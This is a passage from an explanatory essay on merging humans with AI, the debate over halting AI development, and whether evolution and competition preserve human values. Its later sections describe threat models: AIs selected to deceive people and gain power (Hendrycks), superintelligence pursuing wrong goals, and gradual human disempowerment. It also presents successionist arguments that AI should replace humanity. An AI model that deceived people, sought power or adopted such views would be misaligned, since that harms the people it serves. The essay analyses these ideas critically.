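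Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, is trying to avoid the need for surgery. It raised $252 million in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company's mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI invested because it expects such interfaces to give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. This is a case for a better product, and someone could accept it without believing that humans who stay separate from AI are in danger.

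### Four grades of merger

People who habitually rely on AI connect their daily decisions to a service through a screen or a voice. Altman counted close friendship with a chatbot as a possible merge, and Musk says that our phones and computers already form a "digital tertiary layer". Success should mean that people do more of what they would choose on reflection and can still stop using the service.

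A brain-computer interface connects nerve cells to a computer. For a patient, success is regaining speech or control of a device. Musk's argument depends on much more than this, because the AI has to feel like part of the person. When we need food we say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", and he imagines we would think of the AI's ideas as our own in the same way. Urban tried to picture this but could never do so for long, and he kept returning to the thought of an outside system talking to him. Naam thought an interface might eventually let people know a fact the moment they wanted it, but that deep understanding of a book they had never read would take far longer to achieve, if it ever came.

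In gradual replacement, surgeons would swap parts of the brain for artificial ones, as in the last stage of Bernal's scheme. Each new part would connect to the tissue around it, and would succeed if it did the old part's work so well that the person noticed no change. The result would be the same mind in sturdier material, but it would be no smarter and no more closely connected to any AI unless someone also added new parts, as Kurzweil envisions.

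Uploading a person's mind to a computer would not join that person with AI. The uploaded person might think faster than before, but would still live alongside AI systems and have separate aims. Uploading also succeeds only if the mind running in the computer is still that person, which is a separate dispute. Altman called uploading the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it. Musk has suggested that people could store their memories and download them into a robot body, according to CleanTechnica's *Our Future Will Be Controlled By “Combined Will Of The People Of Earth”* (2020).

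The safety argument therefore fits a brain-computer interface much better than it fits the other three. Relying on a chatbot leaves the AI separate from the person, and replacement and uploading change what a person is made of but don't affect any AI's goals.

### Does shared hardware give shared interests?

Two parties share an interest when the same events are good or bad for both. Running on the same machine does not give a computer virus and an antivirus program a shared interest.

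This is true of Musk's own example. The cortex and the limbic system often conflict, as when someone puts off work, but they live and die together and neither can move to another body. The AI that Urban describes runs in the cloud, so it could continue after its user died, and its company could give the same model to millions of other people. The person might therefore lose everything if the union failed, while the AI might lose very little.

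A faster connection would also let the AI learn more about what a person wants and give it more ways to change what they want. Which of these matters more depends on whose goals the AI already serves. Urban worried that hackers might use an implant to alter someone's vote without the voter ever finding out, but the system's owner could do the same more easily.

Altman's essay contains some evidence on this point, but it counts against his view. To show that the merge had begun, he wrote that social media feeds determine how we feel, that he had a very hard time resisting them, and that the algorithms optimise for what their creators tell them to. If that was the start of a merge, closer contact had moved the person toward the algorithm's goals and not the reverse. This is one man's account of a fairly simple technology, but he chose it himself to illustrate the merge.

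A defender of merging could reply that brain signals would help an AI learn what people care about, including things they never put into words. That may be right, and it would be useful, but even with merging, developers would still have to build an AI that acts on what it learns for the person's benefit. If they could do that reliably, a separate AI would be much less dangerous too.

This criticism doesn't refute Musk's argument about power, because rivals can restrain one another without sharing interests. But the argument does depend on nearly everyone having access. Torres asks who will own the computers, and predicts that the billionaires will keep everyone else out. The prediction is speculative, but the question is a good one for any mind that depends on someone else's servers. Altman and Pachocki want to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", meaning an AI with general abilities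 at about the human level. This would be a simpler way to pursue Musk's aim, because nobody would need an implant to use it.

### Russell's objection and the order of events

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) objects to merging with AI on the grounds that a species that needs brain surgery to survive its own inventions probably made a mistake earlier. He traces the mistake to building machines that pursue fixed objectives, and would rather build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and defer to them.

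Merge Labs is trying to address the objection to surgery by using ultrasound, combined with molecules that make nerve signals easier to detect. Its co-founder Mikhail Shapiro wants to reach deep into the brain "without sticking invasive stuff into brain tissue", according to Sourcery's *Merge Labs Raises $252M from OpenAI, Bain, & Gabe Newell*. But Russell objects to having to alter ourselves at all, so a painless method would not resolve his complaint. Kurzweil can reply that he wants the enhancement anyway. That argument is less convincing for people who feel "compelled", in Bloomberg's word, than for those who volunteer.

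The best defense of joining with AI concedes that building superintelligence is a mistake, but argues that people who cannot stop it may reasonably prepare for it. Musk told Urban in 2015 that "we shouldn't build" superintelligence, and he turned to other plans after concluding that his warnings had no effect. Business Insider reported that by 2020 he was offering "If you can't beat 'em, join 'em" as Neuralink's mission statement.

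This reply depends on nobody being able to stop or slow the people building AI, and on the interface being ready in time. Musk himself raised the timing problem when he told Urban that we don't want to develop superintelligence "too far before" we can merge with it. AI is now well ahead of the implants, so anyone who wants to merge for safety has a strong reason to want AI development slowed until the implants catch up.

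## The case against trying to halt the evolution of intelligence

In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, as Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* recounts. He has since changed his approach, and in October 2026 he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that no individual can stop the worldwide AI race, so the only choice is whether to watch or take part. According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, he prefers to take part because people who build the models have a chance to correct them.

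A halt is an enforced stop to building more capable AI, with no fixed end, whereas a pause lasts for a set time or until certain conditions are met. Some people oppose both because they think stopping is impossible, some because they think the attempt is dangerous, and some because they think we have a duty to create greater minds. Refuting one of these arguments does not refute the other two, but people often conflate them. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), a short essay against a proposed ban, asserts all three and adds, "full speed ahead, and the universe will provide".

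### Futility

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the best-known version of the futility argument. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote that work toward superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government were in "deadly fear" of it. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
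2. Many rivals are able to make these advances.
3. A law against an advance restrains only those who obey it.
4. So a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first.

This argument is about competition between institutions and does not depend on biology. It also holds only if superhuman machines are possible, and Vinge allowed that they might not be.

People who use the argument to recommend racing ahead tend to leave out Vinge's further view that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less able, so competition would favour machines without them. He listed human extinction among the possible results. If competition puts people who hold back at a disadvantage, it does the same to people who are careful, and the winners may be those who took the least care.

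Vinge thought that people could influence how the change begins, just as a small push can determine where an avalanche starts. He wanted more work on what he called intelligence amplification, such as human-computer teams at chess tournaments and interfaces that let people guide a program as well as receive its answers.

Kevin Kelly, who proposed the One Machine, argued in his 2010 book *What Technology Wants* that the whole system of tools, laws and ideas has tendencies that its makers did not choose. He thought these tendencies explain why several people so often invent the same thing at once. But he considered only the general form of an invention inevitable, such as the telephone, and not a particular version of it, such as the iPhone.

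Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go much further in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate every job. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and argue that barriers can delay the stream but not stop it. As evidence, they point out that Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigated farms, street grids, currency and standing armies.

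Simultaneous invention shows that no single inventor is indispensable when several are working on the same problem. But Hall and Héroult both wanted cheap aluminium, and no law stopped them from looking for a way to make it, so their success is weak evidence about what happens when governments forbid everyone to try. The evidence also comes only from inventions that somebody made, so it cannot show how many possible inventions were never made.

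Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied to the essay point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He notes that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use wheels for transport, although a handcart needs no animal to pull it. He also complains that the theory is unfalsifiable, because a determinist can say of any technology that people gave up that it offered no decisive advantage. This is a little unfair, because Barnett and his colleagues do say in advance which technologies they think nobody can forgo, those that bring quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. However, they give no measure of "quick" or "overwhelming", which makes it easy to explain away exceptions.

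Nick Bostrom's version in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) is more careful. Under his "Technological Completion Conjecture", people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development efforts "effectively cease". He reasons that general progress in instruments and understanding eventually makes even a neglected technology easy to develop.

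The condition concerns research as a whole and would still hold under a ban on advanced AI alone, so the conjecture implies that such a ban would eventually fail. It sets no date, though, and is compatible with a delay of a thousand years. Bostrom also explains that the conjecture could be false, because a capability might be too difficult ever to reach, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research continues. A permanently successful ban would be an example of the second case, so nobody can use the conjecture to prove that such a ban is impossible. Even if people obtain a capability, they may not use it.

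Effective accelerationism, an online movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped to start in 2022, bases its case on thermodynamics instead. Its founders drew on the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that, in some conditions, matter with an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of that energy. They regard life, markets and AI as products of this tendency, and speak of following the "will of the universe".

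Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. The law does not set how fast entropy must rise, and it does not favour intelligence. A forest fire, for example, dissipates energy much faster than a forest does. A country that closed its AI laboratories would not break any law of physics, so the appeal to thermodynamics adds nothing to Vinge's argument.

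In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit makes a different objection to Mechanize's essay. Kulveit concedes that humanity is not very coordinated today, but sees a trend toward more deliberate large-scale action. A civilisation that could act intentionally could choose which technologies to pursue.

This is an especially serious problem for believers in a planetary superorganism. In Turchin's theory, a new level of control is forming above humanity, like the control that determines when a body's cells stop dividing. An organism with that much control should be able to stop a line of research, and if it can't, it lacks the control that was supposed to make it an organism.

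### The race as a payoff table

A small table makes the argument about rivals more exact. Suppose that two powers, A and B, must each decide whether to halt or build. Each gets 3 points if both halt and 2 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 4 for taking the lead and the other gets 1. A's score comes first in each pair:

| | B halts | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

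A does better by building whether B halts (4 rather than 3) or builds (2 rather than 1). B reasons the same way, so both build and get 2, although each would get 3 if both halted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither side is reckless or wicked.

The table leaves out the chance that an AI escapes everyone's control. Call this chance p, and suppose that the disaster would leave each side with −10. Building alone is now worth 4(1 − p) − 10p, or 4 − 14p. That is less than the 3 points for a joint halt whenever p is above 1/14, or about 7%. At a risk of 10%, whether one side builds or both do, the table becomes:

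| | B halts | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3, 3 | −0.1, 2.6 |
| **A builds** | 2.6, −0.1 | 0.8, 0.8 |

A now prefers to halt if B halts, but still prefers to build if B builds, because halting would expose it to the same disaster with a smaller share of the gains. It is therefore stable for both sides to halt or for both to build, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. Inspections could be enough to keep both sides from building in this case. In the first table, a treaty would also need penalties, because a side that knows its rival has halted still gains by cheating.

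Racing may also make both sides careless. If the risk is 10% with one builder but 20% with two, each side gets −0.4 when both build. That is worse than the −0.1 it would get by halting while the other builds, so each should halt whatever the other does.

These numbers are invented, but they show that Vinge's conclusion does not follow from competition alone. Governments in deadly fear would keep building only if they distrusted one another or if some capable rival was not afraid. A single optimistic power may be enough, because one that put the risk at 2% would expect 3.72 points from building alone, and so would build.

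The futility argument can help make itself true, because two sides that are each convinced that the other will never stop lose their reason to stop. Musk's history is an example. He says he founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google after its co-founder Larry Page seemed not to care whether humans survived, and he started another laboratory, xAI, after falling out with OpenAI. Each decision may have been reasonable, but together they added two competitors to a race he now says nobody can stop.

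### Danger

The argument from danger does not claim that a ban is impossible. It claims that both a partial ban and a complete one would leave us worse off:

1. A partial ban would restrain the more scrupulous developers and leave the lead to the rest.
2. Those who obeyed it would lack the AI they needed to defend themselves.
3. A complete ban would require intrusive policing of the whole world.
4. It would also bring stagnation, because the police would block good changes along with bad ones.
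5. So we should not attempt either.

Mindplex's essay concentrates on the partial ban. It predicts that if the West outlawed superintelligence, China would speed up, North Korea and Iran might build it in secret, and criminals and terrorists might produce black-market versions. The prediction about China is plausible if the ban covers only the West. The prediction about criminals is weaker, at least for the first superintelligence, because a gang would need huge numbers of chips, a lot of electricity and expert staff.

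The essay's remedy is to build a "good" superintelligence first, which the writer compares to nuclear deterrence and antivirus software. Deterrence depends on the enemy fearing retaliation, and a rogue AI may not fear it. Antivirus software is a better comparison, but it is useful because it does what its owner wants. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a well-meaning country that builds one has the same problem as a malicious one.

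Opponents of a ban worry mostly about who owns the AI, while supporters worry mostly about the AI itself. In the payoff table, this is a disagreement about the size of p. But even someone who thinks p is large should admit that a halt would weaken defenses. People who complied would stop improving systems that find software flaws or detect new diseases, while anyone who cheated could go on improving their weapons.

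The economist Robin Hanson is more concerned with a complete ban. In *This Time Is Always Different*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that the powers a committee would need to enforce a global pause seem "scary huge". He knows of no committee that has held back a big change, judged it good, and then let it go ahead. Opponents of a change typically block it indefinitely, so he expects a pause would become a halt.

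Hanson had made a similar point about the "long reflection", a proposal for humanity to deliberate for a very long time before making irreversible changes. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes him as saying that preventing all such change for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. His comparison partly supports the case for a halt, because a ban on a single technology that needs enormous data centres looks more like nuclear arms control than like freezing all change. The resemblance to arms control would be weaker if cheaper computing let people build superintelligence in small, hidden facilities.

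Anyone who fears such enforcement should also fear the Mindplex essay's remedy, a good superintelligence that would "monitor and neutralize rogue AIs" and "enforce global standards". This would give a machine at least as much power as Hanson's committee would have.

Hanson expects stagnation because, he says, regions where people blocked big changes have done badly on average. He therefore wants concrete reasons to think that AI is unusually dangerous before he will resist it. His post lists no cases. In the comments at Overcoming Bias, one person offers nuclear energy as the classic example, and someone else replies that many countries still run reactors. Another commenter observes that this evidence comes from regions whose neighbours went ahead without them. Under a global pause, nobody would fall behind a neighbour, so part of the loss would disappear. But people would still go without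 the technology, and they couldn't look to another region to see what they were missing.

Hanson also thinks that people learn about AI mostly by using it, so they would learn little during a pause. Reason's article makes the same case for trial and error and supports it with a list of failed predictions, such as Bertrand Russell's 1963 estimate that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century. The list is a good reason to distrust confident forecasters, but it is biased on extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. Trial and error works well when people survive their errors, and researchers could still study existing systems during a halt, although they would presumably learn less from them each year.

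### Duty

Some people would oppose a halt even if it were safe and easy to enforce. Their argument has nothing to do with rivals:

1. Minds greater than ours are possible, and their existence or achievements would have immense value.
2. We are able to create them.
3. People who can create something so valuable ought to do so, or at least ought not to prevent it.
4. So we ought not to halt the work that leads to them.

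Many who argue this way are successionists, who believe that AI is humanity's rightful heir and may or should replace it. Their favourite image comes from Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and expected us to retire as parents do. Hanson likewise calls AIs "our descendants, not co-existing rivals". He notes that they learn from our writing and so inherit some of our values, and he is willing to let them disagree with us and win. One of Hanson's readers agreed with Moravec but added that we don't let children drive cars until they are mature enough. The comparison with parenthood therefore gives no reason to hurry, and good parents don't usually expect their children to push them aside.

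The AI researcher Hugo de Garis took a much darker view in *The Artilect War* (2005). He called people who want to build godlike machines Cosmists, because they see this as humanity's task in the cosmos, and their opponents Terrans. He expected the two sides to fight a war that would kill billions, but he still leaned toward the Cosmists. If he is right about the war, the duty to create greater minds would have to outweigh those deaths too, and that is hard to justify with a premise about value that the victims may not share.

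The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on machine learning, has said that we should embrace succession and prepare for it. In a 2025 interview he gave four reasons to think it will happen: humanity has no unified authority or point of view, researchers will discover how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. These are all reasons to think that trying to stop succession would be futile. Sutton argues separately that succession is good, because a universe in which minds design other minds has reached a great new stage, and we can be proud of our part in it.

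Dan Faggella, an entrepreneur who writes about AI's long-term future, shows that the duty argument does not have to lead to acceleration. He wants humanity to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future of life. He thinks it would have to be conscious, and he supports international coordination because companies in a race might build something unworthy. Mindplex's essay calls creating superintelligence a "cosmic destiny and duty" and concludes that opposing any ban is "mandatory". Faggella's position seems more consistent, because a person who cares that much about our successors should care which ones we get, since a bad one might prevent a better one from ever existing.

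### Musk's "biological bootloader"

Musk's remarks about humanity's role have become a test case for distinguishing prediction from approval. In August 2014, three years before Altman, he compared humanity to a computer's start-up program, tweeting that he hoped we were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. He repeated the prediction in April 2025 without saying that he hoped it was wrong or that it was unfortunate.

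Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* takes the 2025 post to mean that humanity's whole point is to produce an AI that will replace it. In Arena's *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Davis sees a man who has given up on his own vision of the future but also feels some awe at a cosmic process. She points out that a computer does not necessarily delete its bootloader, which just has nothing more to do.

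Musk returned to the idea in early October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he said humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still warned about safety. This sounds closer to approval, because he now counts as a success what he had once called unfortunate.

He was clearer in an interview with *Tablet* magazine released on 1 December, which Huxiu also translated. The interviewer asked whether being a bootloader would be a tragedy or a law of nature. Musk expected digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but said this was no reason for humans to step aside. He wanted them to remain as a final safeguard. His favourite future was the one in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which superhuman AIs look after people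 and help them flourish.

So Musk does not endorse replacement, and Oligarch Watch's reading overstates what he wants. But in his ideal world, people would depend on the goodwill of far more powerful machines, much like the house cats he described to Urban.

### From what evolves to what is good

Arguments about the evolution of intelligence often move from "evolution happens" to "superhuman AI must happen" to "superhuman AI is good" without justifying either step.

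The first shift in the meaning of "evolution" is from natural selection, which no government can stop, to design, which a company can decide against. Cultural evolution lies between the two. Companies and states copy what succeeds, and those that fall behind may fail, but laws and treaties partly determine what succeeds. Vinge's argument is about this kind of competition, so it depends on how well laws and treaties can work.

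The second slide is from "is" to "ought". David Hume complained in 1740 that moral writers make this move without explaining it. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore criticised Herbert Spencer on similar grounds, for writing as if "more evolved" meant "better". Transhumanists should find this criticism easy to accept, because they already apply it to ageing. People have always aged and died, but transhumanists do not conclude that ageing is good or that doctors should stop fighting it.

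Not every opponent of a halt makes this mistake. Vinge thought the inevitable might be terrible. Bostrom avoids the word "progress" for the growth of technology, because more capability does not necessarily make things better. Barnett and his colleagues say full automation is inevitable but argue separately that it is desirable, because it could bring medical cures and great wealth. The accelerationists who invoke the will of the universe do make this mistake, and so does Mindplex's essay in assuming that the universe will provide.

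Davis tries to bridge the gap with the idea of function. The purpose of a finch's curved beak is to crack nuts, although nobody designed it. She suggests that building superintelligence could likewise be the purpose of human life, so that "man evolved to mine the silicon". But the beak has that purpose because earlier finches with such beaks ate better and left more offspring. None of our ancestors left more children because their distant descendants would build AI. So by the standard Davis borrows from biology, superintelligence is not our purpose, even though it may be our biggest effect.

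Davis also sees that a purpose would not be enough. She cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined that aliens had bred humanity for food, a purpose few of us would find inspiring. She therefore adds that greater minds might discover whatever meaning the universe has. That is a reason to value them if they choose to look for it, but it doesn't depend on evolution.

A defender can make the argument valid by adding the premise that more intelligence is better. The evolutionary story is then unnecessary, and the argument depends on whether that premise is true of the AI people would build.

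### Can the attempt be both futile and dangerous?

The claim that trying to halt the evolution of intelligence is both futile and dangerous makes most sense if an attempt can fail and still do damage. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, people kept drinking and gangsters took over much of the trade. Similarly, a ban on advancing AI might fail worldwide but succeed in the countries that take their laws seriously, which are the ones the ban's critics want in the lead. Mindplex's essay makes this argument when it supposes that the West adopts a ban "against all odds".

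This reply is consistent, but it implies that policy can change who builds superintelligence, when, and how carefully. If some policies can make these things worse, others may be able to improve them, for instance by slowing all the leaders together. Vinge can accept this, since he thought that people could set the initial conditions. Barnett and his colleagues would find it much harder to accept, because they say that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in the same order and way whatever we choose now.

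Barnett and his colleagues accept that our choices affect the timing, and they end their essay by asking, "Want to help accelerate the inevitable?" Drago compares them to Marx, who called the revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. The comparison doesn't quite refute their position, because a person can hasten something that nobody can prevent. But by the same reasoning other people can delay it, and to argue that they shouldn't, Barnett and his colleagues need to show what would be lost by waiting.

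## The objection that evolution does not protect human values or human control

In the 1960s the American biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put the genetic material of a virus, a long strand of RNA, into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and the raw materials for new strands. They periodically moved a little of the mixture into a fresh tube. The genes the virus uses to build its coat and get into bacteria were useless in the tube, and shorter strands took less time to copy. After 74 transfers the strands had lost 83% of their length. They multiplied much faster than the original and could no longer infect anything.

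Natural selection keeps whatever leaves the most copies under current conditions. Our ancestors kept their capacity for love, music and curiosity because those traits helped them survive and breed, or at least did little harm. Nothing guarantees that these traits will go on helping. Kaj Sotala argues in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) that human values have survived partly because of limits on what people could do. For instance, nobody could gain an advantage by handing all their thinking to an outside program, because that was impossible. Technology removes these limits one by one. Sotala compares AIs that ignore human life and property to Spiegelman's strands, since they carry less of a burden and may outcompete the rest.

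### Bostrom's two scenarios

Nick Bostrom gave the objection its fullest form in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where he criticizes what he calls the Panglossian view, that the long rise from microbes to minds gives us good reason to expect further progress. He first questions the evidence for this view. Suppose life died out before producing intelligence on 99.9% of the planets where it began. Every observer would still live on one of the remaining planets and look back on an unbroken record of success. We would therefore see the same record whether the odds had been good or bad.

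He mainly argues that evolution could keep producing greater complexity and intelligence while everything we value disappears. He describes two ways this might happen.

In the first, "The Mindless Outsourcers", people upload their minds and make many copies. Engineers learn to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload that buys its arithmetic from a specialist firm does better than one that does its own. Soon uploads also buy their language, and then their decisions about how to live. Those that prefer to think for themselves lose ground. The result could be a society full of structures far cleverer than anything alive today, none of them conscious. Bostrom objects to this outcome because "there would be nobody there to benefit", not because machines would have replaced biological bodies.

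He admits that it might not turn out this way. A mathematics module may work well only with a language module made to fit it, and the most efficient bundle of abilities may be about the size of a human mind. But he sees no strong reason to count on it.

In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds stay conscious but spend all their time on repetitive labour, because friendship, games and jokes no longer help anyone compete.

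Bostrom argues that competition could eliminate fun in the future, even though it hasn't in thousands of years of human history, because we live in an unusual period. Few people today try to have as many descendants as possible. Hardly any men, for example, donate to every sperm bank that would accept them. Because people have few children, and children take years to grow up, wealth has grown faster than population. An uploaded mind could copy itself almost at once, and a population of uploads might double in days. No economy could grow that fast, so average income would fall until it barely paid for survival, and anyone who spent time on fun would fall behind.

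Bostrom also considers whether art and play might survive as displays of fitness, like a peacock's tail, but he is doubtful. Many displays exist to attract mates, which uploads would not need. An auditor could also inspect a mind directly, which would make displays unnecessary as evidence of its abilities. Some displays are also wasteful, such as the feasts at which Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed their own wealth. Bostrom returned to both scenarios in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to it, raises the question of whether happiness helps a mind to work harder. If it does, selection would preserve at least happiness.

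### How fast it could happen

A simple model gives a sense of the speed. Suppose that hobbyists spend a share s of their income on things they value for themselves and invest the rest. Maximisers invest everything. Wealth that its owners fully reinvest grows continuously at a rate g, so the hobbyists' wealth grows at (1 − s)g and the ratio between the two groups changes like this:

hobbyists ÷ maximisers = (starting ratio) × e^(−sgt)

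Suppose the hobbyists start with 99% of everything, 99 times the other group's share, and spend 10% of their income on what they enjoy. The two groups are equal when e^(sgt) = 99, which gives t = ln 99 ÷ (sg), or about 46 ÷ g. That takes about 460 years if g is 10% a year, and about 46 years if g is 100% a year, as it might be in an economy of fast-copying minds. After twice that time, the hobbyists hold 1%.

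In this model, nobody steals anything, and the hobbyists grow richer every year. Bostrom distinguishes this outcome from the more familiar one in which the losers run out of resources and die. He counts both as disasters, because the maximisers use up matter and energy that could have supported lives worth living. Some people would accept being a rich minority, though they might object once the majority wrote the laws.

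The model also has a reassuring implication that Bostrom does not mention. When the two groups become equal, the hobbyists' wealth has grown by a factor of 99⁹, or nearly a billion billion, whatever the growth rate. If their energy use rose in proportion, they would need the output of tens of thousands of Suns. Growth would probably slow long before that, so a 10% handicap is unlikely to displace a large majority through growth alone. A bigger handicap is much more dangerous. If the hobbyists spend half their income on what they enjoy, the groups are equal after about 92 years at 10% growth, and the hobbyists' wealth has grown only 99-fold.

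A tax that took a tenth of the maximisers' income would stop the shift by slowing them to the hobbyists' pace. The shift would also stop if hobbies made people about 11% more productive, because the extra output would make up for the time spent on them. The model also assumes that nobody switches groups. If a few hobbyists in each generation became maximisers and none switched back, the shift would be faster.

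### The singleton as a remedy

If things are heading toward such an outcome, Bostrom sees only two ways to avoid it. One is to prevent maximisers from ever arising. Careful copying could stop random mutations, but people also change by learning, and some people alive today would gladly multiply themselves and give up leisure. A society strict enough to prevent all this would stop developing.

The other is to change the incentives by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their inner lives. He doubts that a free market would do this unaided. Powerful maximisers might seize the hobbyists' property or lobby for laws that favour themselves, and anyone who wants hobbyists to exist in the far future has a reason to let others pay to support them.

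A country that passed such taxes alone would fall behind neighbours that did not, and selection would continue between countries. So Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution, meaning a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of powers, a shared moral code that enforces itself, or a benevolent superintelligent machine. It would not have to interfere much in daily life, but he warns that it could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. He does not claim to know that the bad scenarios are the default.

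This argument shares a premise with Vinge's case against a halt, that those who hold back lose to rivals who don't. People who find Vinge convincing should therefore take Bostrom's scenarios seriously. They also have less reason than Bostrom to hope that coordination can prevent those scenarios, because if governments cannot cooperate well enough to stop one technology, they are unlikely to cooperate well enough to steer evolution.

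### Moloch and the fragility of value

The essayist Scott Alexander brought this way of thinking to a wider audience in 2014 with *Meditations on Moloch*, named after the god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone uses one, everyone earns $700. An owner who switches his filter off earns $999 and costs the others only $1 each. The other owners have the same incentive to switch theirs off, and if they all do, nobody earns anything.

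The fish farm example is more general than Bostrom's because it does not require any farm to reproduce or die. Where people compete hard enough for one thing, anyone who sacrifices something else to get it gains an advantage, and the others must make the same sacrifice or lose. Alexander thought that spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and cooperation had so far limited the damage, but he feared that technology would weaken these restraints. His remedy was also a singleton, a superintelligence with human values that would tend the world like a gardener.

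Even if our successors kept most of what we care about without anyone guiding evolution, that might not be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI as an extinction risk, argued this in *Value is Fragile* (2009) with the example of a mind that has every human value except our dislike of boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that this would be lethal.

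The researcher Katja Grace questioned the fragility claim in 2019. She argued that people's values differ a good deal, yet one person's ideal world is not worthless to everyone else, and that machine learning can reproduce something as intricate as a human face without ruining it. This is a good reply to the worry that an AI will learn our values slightly wrong, but it helps less against selection, which would keep changing those values after the AI had learned them.

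### Does selection act on AI?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, applied the argument to AI systems. He argued that AIs meet the three conditions for natural selection, because developers make many different AIs and base new ones on old ones, and companies deploy more of the ones that perform well. He concluded that competition between companies and between armies would favour AIs that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power.

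Hendrycks called such traits "selfish". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with two colleagues, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at people's expense, so an AI can have them without having selfish feelings. For example, an AI that helps engineers build a cleverer but less understandable successor is selfish in this sense, even if everyone involved is pleased with the result.

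The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development looks more like breeding than like evolution in the wild. Wolves became dogs because people mostly kept the tame ones, and buyers of AI also want products that obey. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs that copied themselves without supervision could be as dangerous as Hendrycks fears.

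The comparison with dog breeding is the best answer to Hendrycks, and it shows that competition need not produce wild animals. But breeders select for what they notice and like, which is not always good for the dog or its owner. Bulldogs often struggle to breathe because people liked flat faces. If companies choose AIs by how well they hold a customer's attention or speed up research, they may get traits that nobody asked for. The comparison also weakens as AI takes over more of the choosing, because breeding protects people only while they control it.

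### Institutions that no longer need people

People might lose control even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could slowly lose influence, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government.

People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' need for people matters more, though it is less visible. This need has always given institutions a reason to serve people, even when nobody was deliberately directing them to. They suggest we overlook it because we have never seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

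About 60% of US economic output goes to workers as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because she earns wages herself. If AI does the work, most income will no longer go to workers, and businesses will have less reason to make what workers want.

Culture has depended on people to hold and spread ideas, so an ideology that destroys its followers has tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep a harmful ideology going after it had ruined the people who believed it.

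States have needed taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and even dictators have to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which are funded by oil money and can therefore be less responsive to their citizens. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies and kept order with machines would need its citizens even less.

They object that the obvious remedy, taxing AI to give everyone an income, moves the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend for everything on a government that no longer depended on them. Owning shares may not be enough either. They cite Beren Millidge's observation that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

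In a mild version of this outcome, people would grow richer but make fewer of the decisions that matter. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which now produce remarkable art but have little influence over the states around them. In a severe version, AI systems would bid up the price of land and energy until people could not afford to live.

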